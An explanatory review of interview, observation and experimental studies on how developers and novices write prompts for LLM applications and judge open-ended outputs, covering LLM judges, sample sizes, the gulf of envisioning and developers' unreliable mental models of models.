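# How developers of LLM applications revise prompts and judge outputs: what interview and observation studies found

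## Prompts, open-ended outputs and the ways researchers studied developers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text by estimating which words are likely to follow. Many people meet these models in a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but companies also build them into other products. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from Microsoft, which uses LLMs to generate slides in PowerPoint and to help people answer email in Outlook. An LLM application is software that, while running, sends text to a model and uses the reply.

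Developers of LLM applications steer the model mostly by writing prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language. They then have to decide whether the outputs are good enough to show users. Since 2023, researchers have interviewed developers about this work and watched them do it. Much of the research is about how developers judge outputs, because most outputs can't be checked against a list of correct answers.

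### How an LLM application works

Take a telephone company that wants a short summary of every call to its support line. A developer writes an instruction once:

> Summarise the call below in at most three sentences. State the customer's problem and what the agent promised. Leave out personal data. Call: {transcript}

The word in braces marks an input slot. After each call, the application puts the transcript into the slot, sends the whole text to the model and saves the reply in the customer's record. That whole text is the prompt, and the fixed instruction with its slot is the prompt template. The developer can also add a sample transcript and a good summary of it to the template to show the model what kind of summary to write. Practitioners call this a few-shot example.

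The template has to work for thousands of calls that the developer will never see, whereas a user who dislikes a reply in an ordinary LLM chat can rephrase. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*. They call a prompt that takes variable inputs and runs inside software a "prompt program", and they exclude one-off conversations such as asking ChatGPT about a single error message. Other researchers use different terms for roughly the same thing. Nahar and colleagues write of "LLM-based products", and Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, use "copilot" for software that turns a user's actions into prompts and the model's output into something the user can work with.

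If the developer runs the same transcript through the same template twice, the two summaries may differ. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The customer sounded" the model gives "annoyed" 60%, "upset" 30% and "calm" 10%. Most runs will continue with "annoyed", but some will continue with "upset" or "calm". The model uses the chosen word when predicting what comes next, so one early difference can change the rest of the summary.

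Developers control how random the output is with a setting called temperature. In effect, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The three words in the example get about 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at a temperature of 2. A related setting, top-p, drops the unlikely words. With top-p at 0.9, "calm" could never appear. Parnin and colleagues note that "prompt engineering" often covers tuning these settings as well as wording the prompt.

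### Why a summary has no answer key

If the company had wanted the model to add up the charges on a bill, a line of code could check the output. Charges of 18.40, 7.25 and 31.00 add up to 56.65, and any other total is wrong. Ground truth is a set of correct answers, fixed in advance, that a developer can score outputs against.

Two summaries of the same call can both be accurate and follow the instruction but suit different readers. One might read, "The customer's new router loses its connection every evening. The agent promised a replacement by Friday." Another might read, "The customer called for the third time about a faulty router and threatened to cancel. The agent will send a replacement." A technician would probably prefer the first, which gives the symptom and the date, while a manager who worries about losing customers would want the second, which mentions the threat to cancel. The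 summary is an open-ended output, a reply that can be good or bad in many ways and has no single correct form.

Writing a reference summary in advance is of limited help, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that describes the "Key Problem" of benchmarking as the lack of any automatic method for settling whether two outputs mean the same thing. They also report that Google's NotebookLM team struggled to judge whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, and that neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales proved adequate. Deciding what counts as a fault can also be hard. One interviewee at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that the hardest thing had been answering the question "What is a bug?"

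When there is no ground truth, developers judge an output by criteria, which are stated qualities it should have, such as "contains no personal data" or "at most three sentences". Developers have three ways to find out whether an output is acceptable.

The simplest way to judge an output is to read it. Practitioners call the informal version a vibe check: they try the system and look at what comes out. A reader can notice faults that nobody had thought to list, but reading is slow and has to be repeated after every edit to the prompt template. This is because an edit that fixes one fault can break behaviour that used to work, which software engineers call a regression.

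Developers can also write a criterion as a few lines of code, for example to count the sentences in a summary or search it for anything that looks like a card number. A pass-or-fail check like this is called an assertion. Assertions written in code take almost no compute and return the same result every time, but they are of little use for checking whether the agent really promised a replacement by Friday.

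Developers increasingly use an LLM judge for such criteria, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs or its own. The judge's prompt might contain the transcript, the summary and the question of whether the summary reports any promise the agent did not make. Developers often combine judges with code. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a test application that extracts symptoms, medication and similar facts from transcripts of doctor–patient calls. They used code to check the word count and the presence of six required fields, and an LLM to check that the output contained no personal information. Judges are attractive because they scale. As *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automatic evaluation, points out, a judge follows grading instructions in plain language and can apply them to any number of outputs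 at machine speed.

An LLM judge's grade is also an LLM output, and Shankar and colleagues warn that small changes in the wording of the grading prompt can alter it. Someone therefore has to compare the judge's grades with a person's, and researchers have developed scores for this comparison. The person's own criteria may also shift during grading, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift.

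Better models do not remove the problem, because even when a model makes no arithmetic errors, someone must still decide which of two accurate summaries the company should want. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. Their claim is about performance, but their evidence also illustrates the judging problem, because they needed expert reviewers to read the papers to find out whether AI agents could do open-ended research.

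### How researchers study developers

Most of what is known about these habits comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of topics but follows up freely on what the participant says. Interviews depend on participants' memory, so Liang and colleagues tried to reduce errors of memory by asking each of their 20 developers about the most recent prompt program they had written. During the interviews, 17 developers opened the prompt itself.

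In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task, so the researcher sees what they do and hears their reasons for it. Shankar and colleagues gave nine practitioners remote control of a screen for up to 40 minutes and asked them to build a set of assertions with a tool called EvalGen. Because the participants' own data might be confidential, the researchers supplied the task, which was to identify well-known people and other entities in tweets. This made the study somewhat less realistic, since nobody's product depended on the grades.

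Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) used a design probe, which is a tool that researchers build to provoke behaviour they want to study. Ten people used it to create chatbots by writing prompts, and the researchers studied the participants' difficulties more than the quality of the chatbots.

Interviews and recordings produce hundreds of pages of transcript. In thematic analysis, researchers label passages with short codes and group the codes into themes. Two members of van der Maden's team coded three interviews separately, compared their codes and agreed on a shared list, which the team revised as the analysis continued. For example, the team merged "organizational tradeoffs" and "organizational tension" because they overlapped.

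Grounded theory starts from the same kind of labelling but aims to explain how something works. Researchers collect and analyse data at the same time so that each round of analysis can guide whom they recruit next. Liang and colleagues looked for developers who used different kinds of models or worked for different kinds of organisations from those already in the study, because they were the most likely to contradict the emerging explanation. They also sent a draft of the findings to their participants and one outside researcher. Nine people replied and generally agreed with the findings.

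Researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Liang and colleagues reached it after 14 interviews but continued to 20 to check whether their observations held in other settings, including startups and open-source projects. Saturation depends on which people a researcher can reach. Interviews with 14 developers from overlapping circles may stop yielding new information well before they cover the range of experience in the profession.

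Coding involves interpretation, so researchers often check whether two people label the same passages alike. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Liang and colleagues report high kappas of 0.89 and 0.81 for two interviews, but the second coder only had to choose categories for passages the first had already highlighted. Nahar and colleagues report raw agreement of 80% on one interview. If chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, the kappa would be 0.6; with many codes to choose from, chance agreement is lower and the kappa is closer to 0.8. Both studies' figures measure how consistently the coders labelled the interviews,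 not whether participants described their work accurately.

### What samples of 9 to 26 people can establish

Most of the main observation and interview studies have between 9 and 26 participants, which is enough to establish that a behaviour exists and to work out how it comes about. If one developer in ten has some habit, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one who has it, and a sample of nine has a 61% chance.

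Estimating how common the habit is takes far more people. If 10 of 20 randomly chosen developers report it, the 95% confidence interval for the whole profession runs from about 27% to 73%, so the habit could belong to a minority of developers or to most of them.

These samples are not random. Shankar and colleagues recruited through a Twitter post addressed to people interested in "who validates the validators", and took the first nine who qualified. Van der Maden and colleagues used professional networks, social media and industry conferences. Parnin and colleagues recruited 14 of their 26 engineers from inside Microsoft and excluded people with extensive machine-learning experience, so some of the difficulties they recorded may be specific to newcomers. A count such as "twelve of nineteen participants" describes only those nineteen people, and some of the other seven may not have mentioned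 the practice because they were never asked about it.

A larger sample can still be narrow. *Development in times of hype* (2024), by Dolata and colleagues, covers 52 freelance developers, but the researchers recruited them from a single platform, Upwork.

Researchers often follow interviews with a survey to reach more people. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and based their survey questions on what they heard. They emailed the survey to 12,878 practitioners and received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned work on LLMs. If those 182 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. But fewer than 3% of those invited replied, and people who answer a survey about the difficulties of LLM work may have more difficulties than colleagues who don't.

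Records of actual edits don't depend on what developers remember or report. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 GitHub repositories, and *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) draws on logs from a company's prompting tool. Researchers can see from these records what people changed, but often have to guess why.

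Some of the evidence may also be out of date. Liang and colleagues caution that the model behaviour they observed, such as sensitivity to small changes in wording, may not last as models change. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) adds that existing interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents, applications in which the model chooses its own steps and uses other software. This is slightly overstated, since five of Liang's 20 participants had built an agent, but most of the interviews do concern simpler applications.

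The table gives the main studies in order of publication, with the dates of data collection and the models where known.

| Study | Dates | Participants or material | Method | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues | Published 2023 | 10 people building chatbots | Design probe | – |
| Parnin and colleagues | Published 2023 | 26 software engineers, 14 of them at Microsoft | Semi-structured interviews with thematic analysis; two brainstorming sessions | – |
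| *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* | Published 2024 | Prompting sessions of 57 users | Analysis of usage logs | Several hosted LLMs |
| *Development in times of hype* | Published 2024 | 52 freelance developers | Interviews with thematic analysis | – |
| Shankar and colleagues | Published 2024 | 9 industry practitioners | Think-aloud with the EvalGen tool, then a short interview | GPT-3.5-Turbo for the outputs; GPT-4 for suggesting criteria and writing assertions |
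| Nahar and colleagues | Published 2024 | 26 interviewees and 332 survey respondents (182 on LLM work), all at Microsoft | Interviews, then a survey | – |
| Tafreshipour and colleagues | Published 2024 | 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub repositories | Repository analysis | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Published 2025 | 20 developers | Semi-structured interviews with grounded theory | Participants' own choice: closed models for 17, open models for 3 |
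| van der Maden and colleagues | Interviews February to May 2025; published 2026 | 19 practitioners from various sectors | Semi-structured interviews with reflexive thematic analysis | Participants' own choice, mostly models reached over the internet |

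## Watching non-experts write prompts

People who have never programmed can write prompts, because prompts are in ordinary language. To find out how well they do it, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people with little or no experience of prompting try to improve a cooking chatbot. Each participant worked for up to an hour while thinking aloud. The chatbot ran on text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

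Participants had no answer key and judged each change to the prompt by reading the bot's replies, so the study shows how they judged outputs as well as how they wrote prompts.

### A tool that allowed systematic testing

The study used BotDesigner, a no-code tool, as its design probe. Users edited the prompt's text and then chatted with the bot to see how it behaved.

BotDesigner also let users test a prompt systematically. Users could mark a bad reply as an error and label it. An error browser collected the labelled replies so users could try a new version of the prompt at the same points in the saved conversations.

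Suppose a user has labelled eight bad replies to requests for recipes. Three leave out the quantities, three skip a step, and two are curt. The user adds "Give the quantity of every ingredient" to the prompt and reruns all eight cases. If the quantities now appear but four replies skip a step instead of three, the user has found both an improvement and a regression in a couple of minutes. The user can test every later revision on the same hard cases, although they aren't ground truth because they include no correct replies.

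Participants made little use of these functions. They mostly judged the bot by chatting with it.

### How a session went

A typical participant began by playing a home cook and talking to the bot until it gave a reply that seemed wrong or dull. The participant then stopped, added an instruction to the prompt to deal with that reply, and had another short conversation to see whether the instruction had worked. If the new reply seemed right, the participant considered the problem solved and looked for another one. If not, the participant reworded the instruction, asked the interviewer for help or dropped the idea.

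Testing a change once and moving on works badly for prompts, because a prompt's effect varies from one conversation to the next. It is a sensible way to learn most software, since someone who clicks "Bold" in a word processor and sees bold text has learned what the button does. With prompts, it also leaves earlier repairs unchecked, because a participant working on the fourth fault has no particular reason to reread the replies that revealed the first.

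According to Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, the participants struggled because they drew general conclusions from single replies and expected the bot to respond to instructions as a person would.

### Drawing conclusions from one reply

One participant, P2, wanted the bot to be funny and added "Tell some jokes" to the prompt. P2 saw no effect and concluded that the bot could not tell jokes. Other participants made the opposite mistake of trusting an instruction because it had worked once.

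A single reply is weak evidence of whether an instruction works. An instruction that produces the desired behaviour in 40% of conversations fails in one trial with probability 0.6 and in two consecutive trials with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A person who gives up after two failures will therefore discard more than a third of such instructions, although many of them would have been worth refining.

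The same figures show how strongly a run of failures should count against an instruction. Suppose P2 had thought it equally likely, before trying anything, that the instruction worked 40% of the time and that it never worked. The table gives the probability, after several failures in a row, that the instruction never works.

| Failures in a row | Chance of this run if the instruction works 40% of the time | Probability that it never works |
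|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% |
| 5 | 8% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99% |

One failure should move P2 only from 50% to 63%. Five would justify giving up.

A single success can also mislead. If a participant tries the instruction that works 40% of the time, sees it work once and stops testing, the bot will still misbehave in most conversations. Comparing two instructions is harder still. If one works 40% of the time and another 80%, and a person tries each once, only the better one will work in 48% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8). Only the worse one will work in 8%, and the two will give the same result in the remaining 44%.

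These calculations assume that the trials are independent. With the temperature near zero, rerunning the same conversation gives almost the same reply, so a person needs to start a different conversation to learn anything new. The error browser made this easier by keeping replies from several conversations in one place.

The number of usable instructions the ten participants discarded is unknown, because counting them would have required measuring the success rate of every abandoned prompt.

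### Expecting the bot to behave like a person

Participants preferred giving the bot instructions to showing it examples, even after they had seen few-shot examples work. This would be normal with a human assistant, for whom an instruction like "be encouraging" is usually enough. But for a model that continues text, a sample conversation is often a clearer guide, because it contains the pattern that the next reply should follow.

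Non-experts were also surprised by how models handled prohibitions. A person would find "Do not say ABC" easy to obey, but a model given that instruction could still reply with ABC. This is probably because the prohibition puts the unwanted words into the prompt, and words already in the text tend to become more probable in what comes next.

Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a page from a funder of the research, also mentions that participants were polite to the bot and reluctant to repeat instructions. The politeness probably did no harm, but the reluctance to repeat may have made their prompts less effective, since an instruction can work in one part of a prompt and fail in another.

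These expectations were a reasonable starting point, since the bot conversed in fluent English and most participants' only relevant experience was conversation with people. But participants kept them despite contrary evidence, as their preference for instructions over examples shows. They seem to have revised their beliefs about what the bot could do very quickly, after a single reply in failures like P2's, yet hardly changed their beliefs about how to talk to it.

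### How far to trust the Johnny study

Part of the difficulty came from the model. For *Herding AI Cats*, also published in 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and a team of experts used BotDesigner to build a cooking bot with the charm of Carla Lalli, the chef in *Bon Appétit*'s *Back-to-Back Chef* videos. The team could often find a prompt for a particular behaviour, but whether it worked depended heavily on its wording and its position in the whole prompt. Prompts that worked separately didn't always work together, and it was very hard to get the bot to say that it didn't know something. The team ended up with highly prescriptive prompts, which lost much of the flexibility that makes an LLM attractive for a chatbot.

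*Herding AI Cats* is a team's account of its own project and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much expertise helps. It does make it unlikely that the ten novices failed only because they were novices, since experienced developers also have unreliable mental models of what an LLM will do.

The sample of novices leaned towards people with backgrounds in science and technology, and some could program, so it was not typical of the public. Their backgrounds probably make the main finding stronger, because programmers have at least heard of testing, and people without that training would be unlikely to test more. The interviewers also gave hints when participants got stuck. Participants working alone might have abandoned more ideas or never tried an example.

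Participants' neglect of the error browser is harder to interpret. Collecting and labelling faults takes time, and the benefit comes later, when the prompt has changed many times and real users depend on it. Participants had an hour, an unfamiliar tool and a bot that nobody would use for cooking, so some may have decided that systematic testing wasn't worth the effort. This doesn't explain P2's conclusion about jokes, because P2 could have said "I haven't tested this enough to know" but instead said what the bot couldn't do.

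### The gulf of envisioning

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues attribute the failures to what people believed about the model. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) starts with what people know about their own goals. Subramonyam and colleagues base their theoretical account on cognitive psychology and did not test it on users.

Researchers who study software interfaces have long distinguished two gaps. The gulf of execution separates what a person wants to do from the actions the system offers. The gulf of evaluation separates what the system displays from the person's understanding of it. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that LLMs narrow the gulf of execution, because the user can state an intention instead of finding the right menu or button. But the user must first form that intention. Designers of older interfaces could take this step for granted,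 since a person who opens a calculator already knows which numbers to add.

Their example is a toast for a friend's retirement party. "Write a toast for Taylor" is a goal, and the model will return something that resembles a toast. A better prompt would mention that Taylor is the user's best friend, that the speech should last about five minutes and be both warm and funny, and that Taylor is looking forward to playing golf. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between the user's initial intention and a prompt like this one. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it according to three things the user may not know:

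- What the task should be. A request to cut two pages to one leaves open which points matter and which details can go. A person who did the cutting would settle these questions along the way, whereas a person who delegates it has to foresee them. The paper calls this the capability gap, though it concerns the user's plan more than the model's abilities.
- How to instruct the model. Even a user with a clear plan may not know which words will convey it, because small differences in wording can change the output a great deal. This is the instruction gap.
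- What to expect from the output. A user who has not thought about what the toast should contain has nothing to compare the model's toast with. Subramonyam and colleagues call this the intentionality gap, and say that such a user will struggle to answer the question "Can the LLM do better?"

Skipping the planning can still be rational, because thinking through a toast takes effort and a bare request often produces an adequate one. The user can then ask for changes, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people tend to become attached to the first version they see and polish it without considering a different kind of toast.

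On the envisioning account, "Tell some jokes" was underspecified, because P2 had not said what sort of jokes, how many, or whether they should come during the cooking or at the end. A fuller instruction might have worked more often, and P2 would have known better what to look for. But planning alone would not have prevented P2's mistake, because a well-specified instruction can still fail on a given trial. P2 probably needed both to run more trials, as the Johnny account suggests, and to decide what a funny cooking bot is, as the envisioning account suggests.

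The claim that planning helps people judge is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of artists making still-life drawings, in which experts gave higher ratings to work by those who handled and rearranged the objects. But that study was about making things rather than judging them, and the artists who explored more may have been better artists to begin with. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge for designers.

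### Teaching novices to state requirements

Novices may fail partly because they leave out what they want. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training them to state it helps, in a randomised experiment with 30 prompting novices, 15 in each group.

In the test, participants had to reproduce an existing application by writing a prompt for it. For a trip-advice chatbot, they read two or three sample chats and tried to work out the instructions behind them. For a game such as noughts and crosses, they played a customised version and had to describe it well enough for an LLM to program it. The researchers had a list of the correct requirements for each application. Half of a participant's score was the share of these requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the other half was the share of the desired features that appeared in the output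 of GPT-4o, the model used for the test.

Between the two tests, the control group watched a 20-minute video on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT. The other group spent the 40 minutes practising how to state requirements, without writing any complete prompts. They described an application to a tutoring chatbot, which compared their description with the list and gave hints about anything missing or wrong. When a requirement for the game Tetris was vague, the tool could generate a program based on a wrong interpretation of it. For example, "Use keys to move pieces" might produce a game that let pieces move upwards.

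The trained group's average score rose from 22% to 41%. The control group, which started at 25%, gained less than one percentage point. After the final test, participants could try one of their prompts in ChatGPT and revise it. In the control group, five people changed nothing, eight made only superficial edits, such as to wording or grammar, and two changed a requirement. In the trained group, eight people changed requirements, five of them with complete success.

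The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the training. The researchers designed both the lesson and the test, and the lesson trained the same skill that made up half the score. The trained group also spent longer on the final test, 19 minutes against 14. But the applications in the final test were new to the participants, and the trained group's output scores rose by about 13 points, so they had learned more than how to meet the grading criteria.

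After training, participants omitted an average of 3.2 requirements, down from 5.6, but made slightly more errors in the ones they stated. Omissions were more closely associated with poor output than errors were. Ma and colleagues infer that the model can correct a mistaken requirement but can't supply a missing one. The claim about missing requirements is safer, because participants averaged less than one error each, too few to show much about how errors affect output.

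Software that rewrites prompts did not close the gap between the control and trained groups either. Ma and colleagues ran every prompt through Prompt Maker, a popular tool for this. The control group's gain rose to about 7 points with the tool, but the trained group gained 19 points without it. Prompt Maker could add common features, such as a message for a drawn game. It did not add the instruction to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it, because nothing in those prompts suggested that the user wanted it.

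Participants in this experiment could look at the original application to see what they were aiming for, which limits what the experiment shows about judging outputs. Someone inventing a new chatbot has to discover the requirements while reading the outputs.

Novices evidently have trouble expressing what they want, in addition to judging the output. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions who wrote prompts for code. The students struggled to write and edit their prompts, even though the problems were at their level and software checked whether the resulting code was correct. They solved 57% of the problems, according to Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*.

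Tran, Marwan and Price tested a shorter remedy with 55 engineering students. One group had a 45-minute lesson in writing prompts for code, using a template that asked for the input, the output, how to get from one to the other, and an example. The other group spent the same time learning to trace what a piece of code does. Before and after the lessons, all the students solved eight problems in which they studied pairs of inputs and outputs, worked out the rule and prompted an LLM to write a function that followed it.

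The prompting group improved by 10.8 percentage points and the code-tracing group by 1.1. The estimated advantage was about three quarters of a problem out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems (p = 0.056). A benefit is likely but not certain. Only the prompting group had practice with the test format, which may explain some of the advantage.

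After the lesson, the code-tracing group rated their ability to write prompts, judge an LLM's output and complete programming tasks with one about 22 percentage points higher than before, though their test scores had hardly changed. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, because learning to read code may have made them better at checking it, which the test didn't measure directly. But anyone who evaluates a prompting course by asking students how they feel about it will probably overrate it.

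### What has changed with newer models

Ma and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same prompts with o3-mini, a reasoning model that follows instructions better than GPT-4o. Output scores rose by about 10 points, and the trained group's gain grew from 19 to 23 points while the control group's was still only 2. The correlation between the quality of the stated requirements and the quality of the output rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The better model did more of what people asked for, so leaving out requirements mattered at least as much as before.

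Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer ones may infer more of what a user wants but hasn't said, and they can ask questions when an instruction is vague. Ma and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because a model with a strong default, such as drawing Connect Four pieces as circles, may have no sign that the user wanted something else.

Later studies found several of the same failures as the 2022 sessions. Novices still reword prompts without changing what they ask for, as most of Ma's control group did. They also test too few cases. Many participants never saw what the game did in a draw, so they left the draw message out of their prompts. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students doing data science homework, found that novices tended to turn to the model in response to difficulties. Students with more technical experience gave clearer context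 and broke the task into parts.

Other findings may be out of date. A model that follows instructions well should obey a fairly simple one like "Do not say ABC" more often than text-davinci-002 did. People who expect an LLM to respond to plain instructions are wrong less often now than they were in 2022. It is harder to say whether people still give up after one failure, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues report how many conversations a participant tried before deciding that a prompt worked.

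Non-experts seem to improve more slowly at judging outputs than at writing prompts, and rewording a prompt is little help to someone who can't tell whether the new answer is better. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, demonstrations and extra time helped students write clearer prompts, but they still found it hard to evaluate the results. The everyday ChatGPT users in *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) had learned to rephrase their prompts and add constraints, and they felt able to catch mistakes in subjects they knew, such as programming. One who asked about aerospace engineering and another who asked about the latest AI tools were much less sure what to make of the answers.

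## Interviews with developers on writing and debugging prompts

Unlike the novices, professional developers know how to test software and can work on one prompt for weeks. Yet in interviews they describe much the same routine of changing a prompt, reading some outputs and changing it again. They also describe problems that take too long to appear in a one-hour session, such as losing old versions of a prompt or finding that a finished prompt no longer works because the provider has updated the model.

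### Three interview studies and a follow-up

Parnin and colleagues wanted to interview ordinary software engineers who were new to LLMs. They used a 20-question survey to exclude AI specialists and people who only used tools like ChatGPT, and to select participants who spent at least 20 hours a week on AI features. They found the 12 engineers from outside Microsoft through a recruiting website. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. At the end, the researchers showed the engineer a diagram of the steps in building a copilot, and after each session the researchers corrected the diagram.

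The 20 developers in the study by Liang and colleagues were more varied. Eight worked at large technology companies, six at universities, and the rest at startups or on freelance, personal or open-source projects. The median participant had 8.5 years of programming experience and had written ten prompt programs.

*Development in times of hype* covers freelancers, who worked without an organisation's support and depended on good reviews from clients. They said that clients had inflated expectations and that trial-and-error prompting made the effort needed for a job uneven. A freelancer who can't predict how many rounds a prompt will take will find it hard to quote a price.

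All three studies rely on what developers remember. Interviewees can forget the attempts they abandoned, and Parnin and colleagues warn that they may describe what they believe they ought to do rather than what they do. Parnin's team therefore kept asking for examples from recent work. Liang's team had most participants open their prompts, and asked about difficulties before the overall process so that describing the process wouldn't influence answers about difficulties. Seeing a prompt can remind a developer why an instruction is there, but the prompt contains only the edits that were kept. Dolata and colleagues compared their findings with four earlier reviews of research on AI software. This comparison can show whether other researchers found the same things, but it can't correct errors in what interviewees remembered.

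Watching developers work is a better check on how they revise prompts than interviewing them. In a follow-up study, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first analyzed unused parts of 16 of the interviews, which dated from February to August 2024. They then watched eight developers change prompts in their own projects while thinking aloud, for an average of 47 minutes each, and surveyed 50 developers, including those eight. The interviews yielded 41 questions that developers ask while changing a prompt, and the observed sessions and participants' comments added nine. The eight were graduate students, most of them experienced programmers, working on coursework or personal projects, so they were under less pressure than a product team.

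### Playgrounds and the formats models prefer

Most of Parnin's interviewees began in a playground, a web page where a developer can type a prompt, adjust settings such as temperature and read the reply at once. One recalled that in the early days "we just wrote a bunch of crap to see if it worked". A playground suits this approach because a few tries are often enough to show whether a model can do a task at all. The work became tiresome when they had to allow for unusual inputs.

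Engineers began a second round of trial and error when the reply had to go into a product. Software can't easily use free text, so they often asked for JSON, a format that gives every piece of data a label. The replies had stray quotation marks or contained objects that the specification didn't allow.

One engineer's team wanted the model to propose the folders and files for a new software project. They spent a lot of time trying to get it to return a JSON list, then noticed that models tended to draw file structures as plain-text trees. The team let the model draw the tree and wrote ordinary code to read it. The engineer concluded that when a model tends to use one format, forcing it into another seems to produce more errors.

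The team had accepted the model's habit and changed the part of the application they could control. Developers probably need this trick less now. By 2024, one of Liang's interviewees was using a setting that made GPT-3.5 reply in JSON. But such a setting controls only the form of the reply, so a call summary can be valid JSON and still leave out the promised router.

### How developers form beliefs about a model

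Liang and colleagues describe prompt writing as a loop. A developer writes a prompt based on a belief about how the model will behave. The output confirms or contradicts the belief, and the developer revises it and writes the next prompt. The researchers call the accumulated beliefs a mental model.

Suppose the telephone company's developer believes the model will recognise personal data, so the template says only "Leave out personal data". A summary then includes the customer's street. The developer concludes that the model doesn't count an address as personal data, and adds "including names, addresses and account numbers". The next five summaries contain no personal data. The conclusion may still be wrong, because the model may have missed the instruction in a long prompt, or the first error may have been due to random variation in the model's output. The developer has little reason to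 find out, since the edit seems to have worked.

Prompts grow as developers add fixes like this, and some of the fixes are odd. One interviewee, who had written more than 100 prompt programs, wanted short explanations of computer code. The developer asked for an explanation that a sixth grader who didn't know programming could understand, but the results were too long. The developer then added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and "for some reason" the explanations got shorter.

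Eleven of the 20 developers interviewed said they were not always confident in their beliefs about the model. They included people who had written 40, 35 and 20 prompt programs. One said, "I have never been confident", and didn't expect that to change.

Even with practice, developers can over-generalise from a few outputs, as the novices did, because outputs vary from run to run. They also can't inspect a model as they would code. Five interviewees asked the model to explain its own behaviour and found the answers helpful, but research on language models has found that such explanations don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its output.

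Developers' beliefs about prompting can conflict. Nine of the 20 interviewees put few-shot examples in their prompts, whereas three avoided them because they thought the model would imitate the examples too closely. One of the three generated educational material and complained of "very repetitive and monotonous output". Both groups could be right about their own tasks, since repetition is a fault in teaching material but useful in a classifier that should always answer in the same form. But the task can't explain all of the disagreement, because another interviewee who generated educational material did use examples. Published advice doesn't resolve such conflicts, and six interviewees doubted that the recommended practices improved their prompts.

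Even correct beliefs about what works in a prompt can become outdated when the model changes. Four interviewees had seen prompts break when they switched models. One team had to rewrite many prompts after what it considered a minor version change "broke almost everything". Another developer's code searched the reply for a fixed pattern, and failed when a new model formatted its replies differently. A prompt full of repairs is especially likely to break, because each repair, such as the remark about sixth graders, compensates for one model's behavior and might do nothing on the next.

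Liang and colleagues conclude that developers' mental models are unreliable, but much of their evidence is what developers said about their own confidence. They did not ask anyone to predict an output and then check the prediction, so the interviews can't show whether developers who have written more prompts predict outputs better. Experience probably helps somewhat, since eight interviewees drew on intuition from earlier prompts and four found experience or intuition useful in debugging.

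### Requirements that developers find in the outputs

Developers also change their minds about what they want. One interviewee, who had built an agent for software testing, said that "like 80%" of the requirements came from observing outputs and added, "I knew what I wanted 20% of the time." These figures are one person's impression. No other interviewee gave a comparable estimate, but several described similar experiences.

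Some of the requirements had existed from the start, but the developers hadn't stated them. Seven interviewees traced bad outputs to vague or contradictory prompts rather than to model errors. The telephone company's developer, for example, may never have thought about calls in which the customer swears. A human assistant would probably leave the swearing out of the record without being told. After reading a summary that quotes the swearing in full, the developer realises that the template needs a rule.

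Five interviewees also added new features to their requirements after seeing that the model could do more than they had expected. For example, a developer who notices that call summaries often convey how annoyed the customer was might decide to have the application flag angry callers. Discoveries can also force a compromise. One team made several rounds of changes to balance the quality of replies against how long users had to wait.

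Professionals therefore still have some of the trouble novices have in envisioning a finished output. They are probably better at listing requirements in advance, but the list depends partly on how the model behaves on real inputs, so a developer can't write a complete set of checks before reading outputs.

### When a new instruction disables an old one

Eight of Liang's interviewees said they had run into regressions while developing a prompt, often after adding requirements. One said that earlier instructions would suddenly "deactivate". Another had found that a model given many guidelines followed only some of them, especially when the guidelines conflicted or overlapped.

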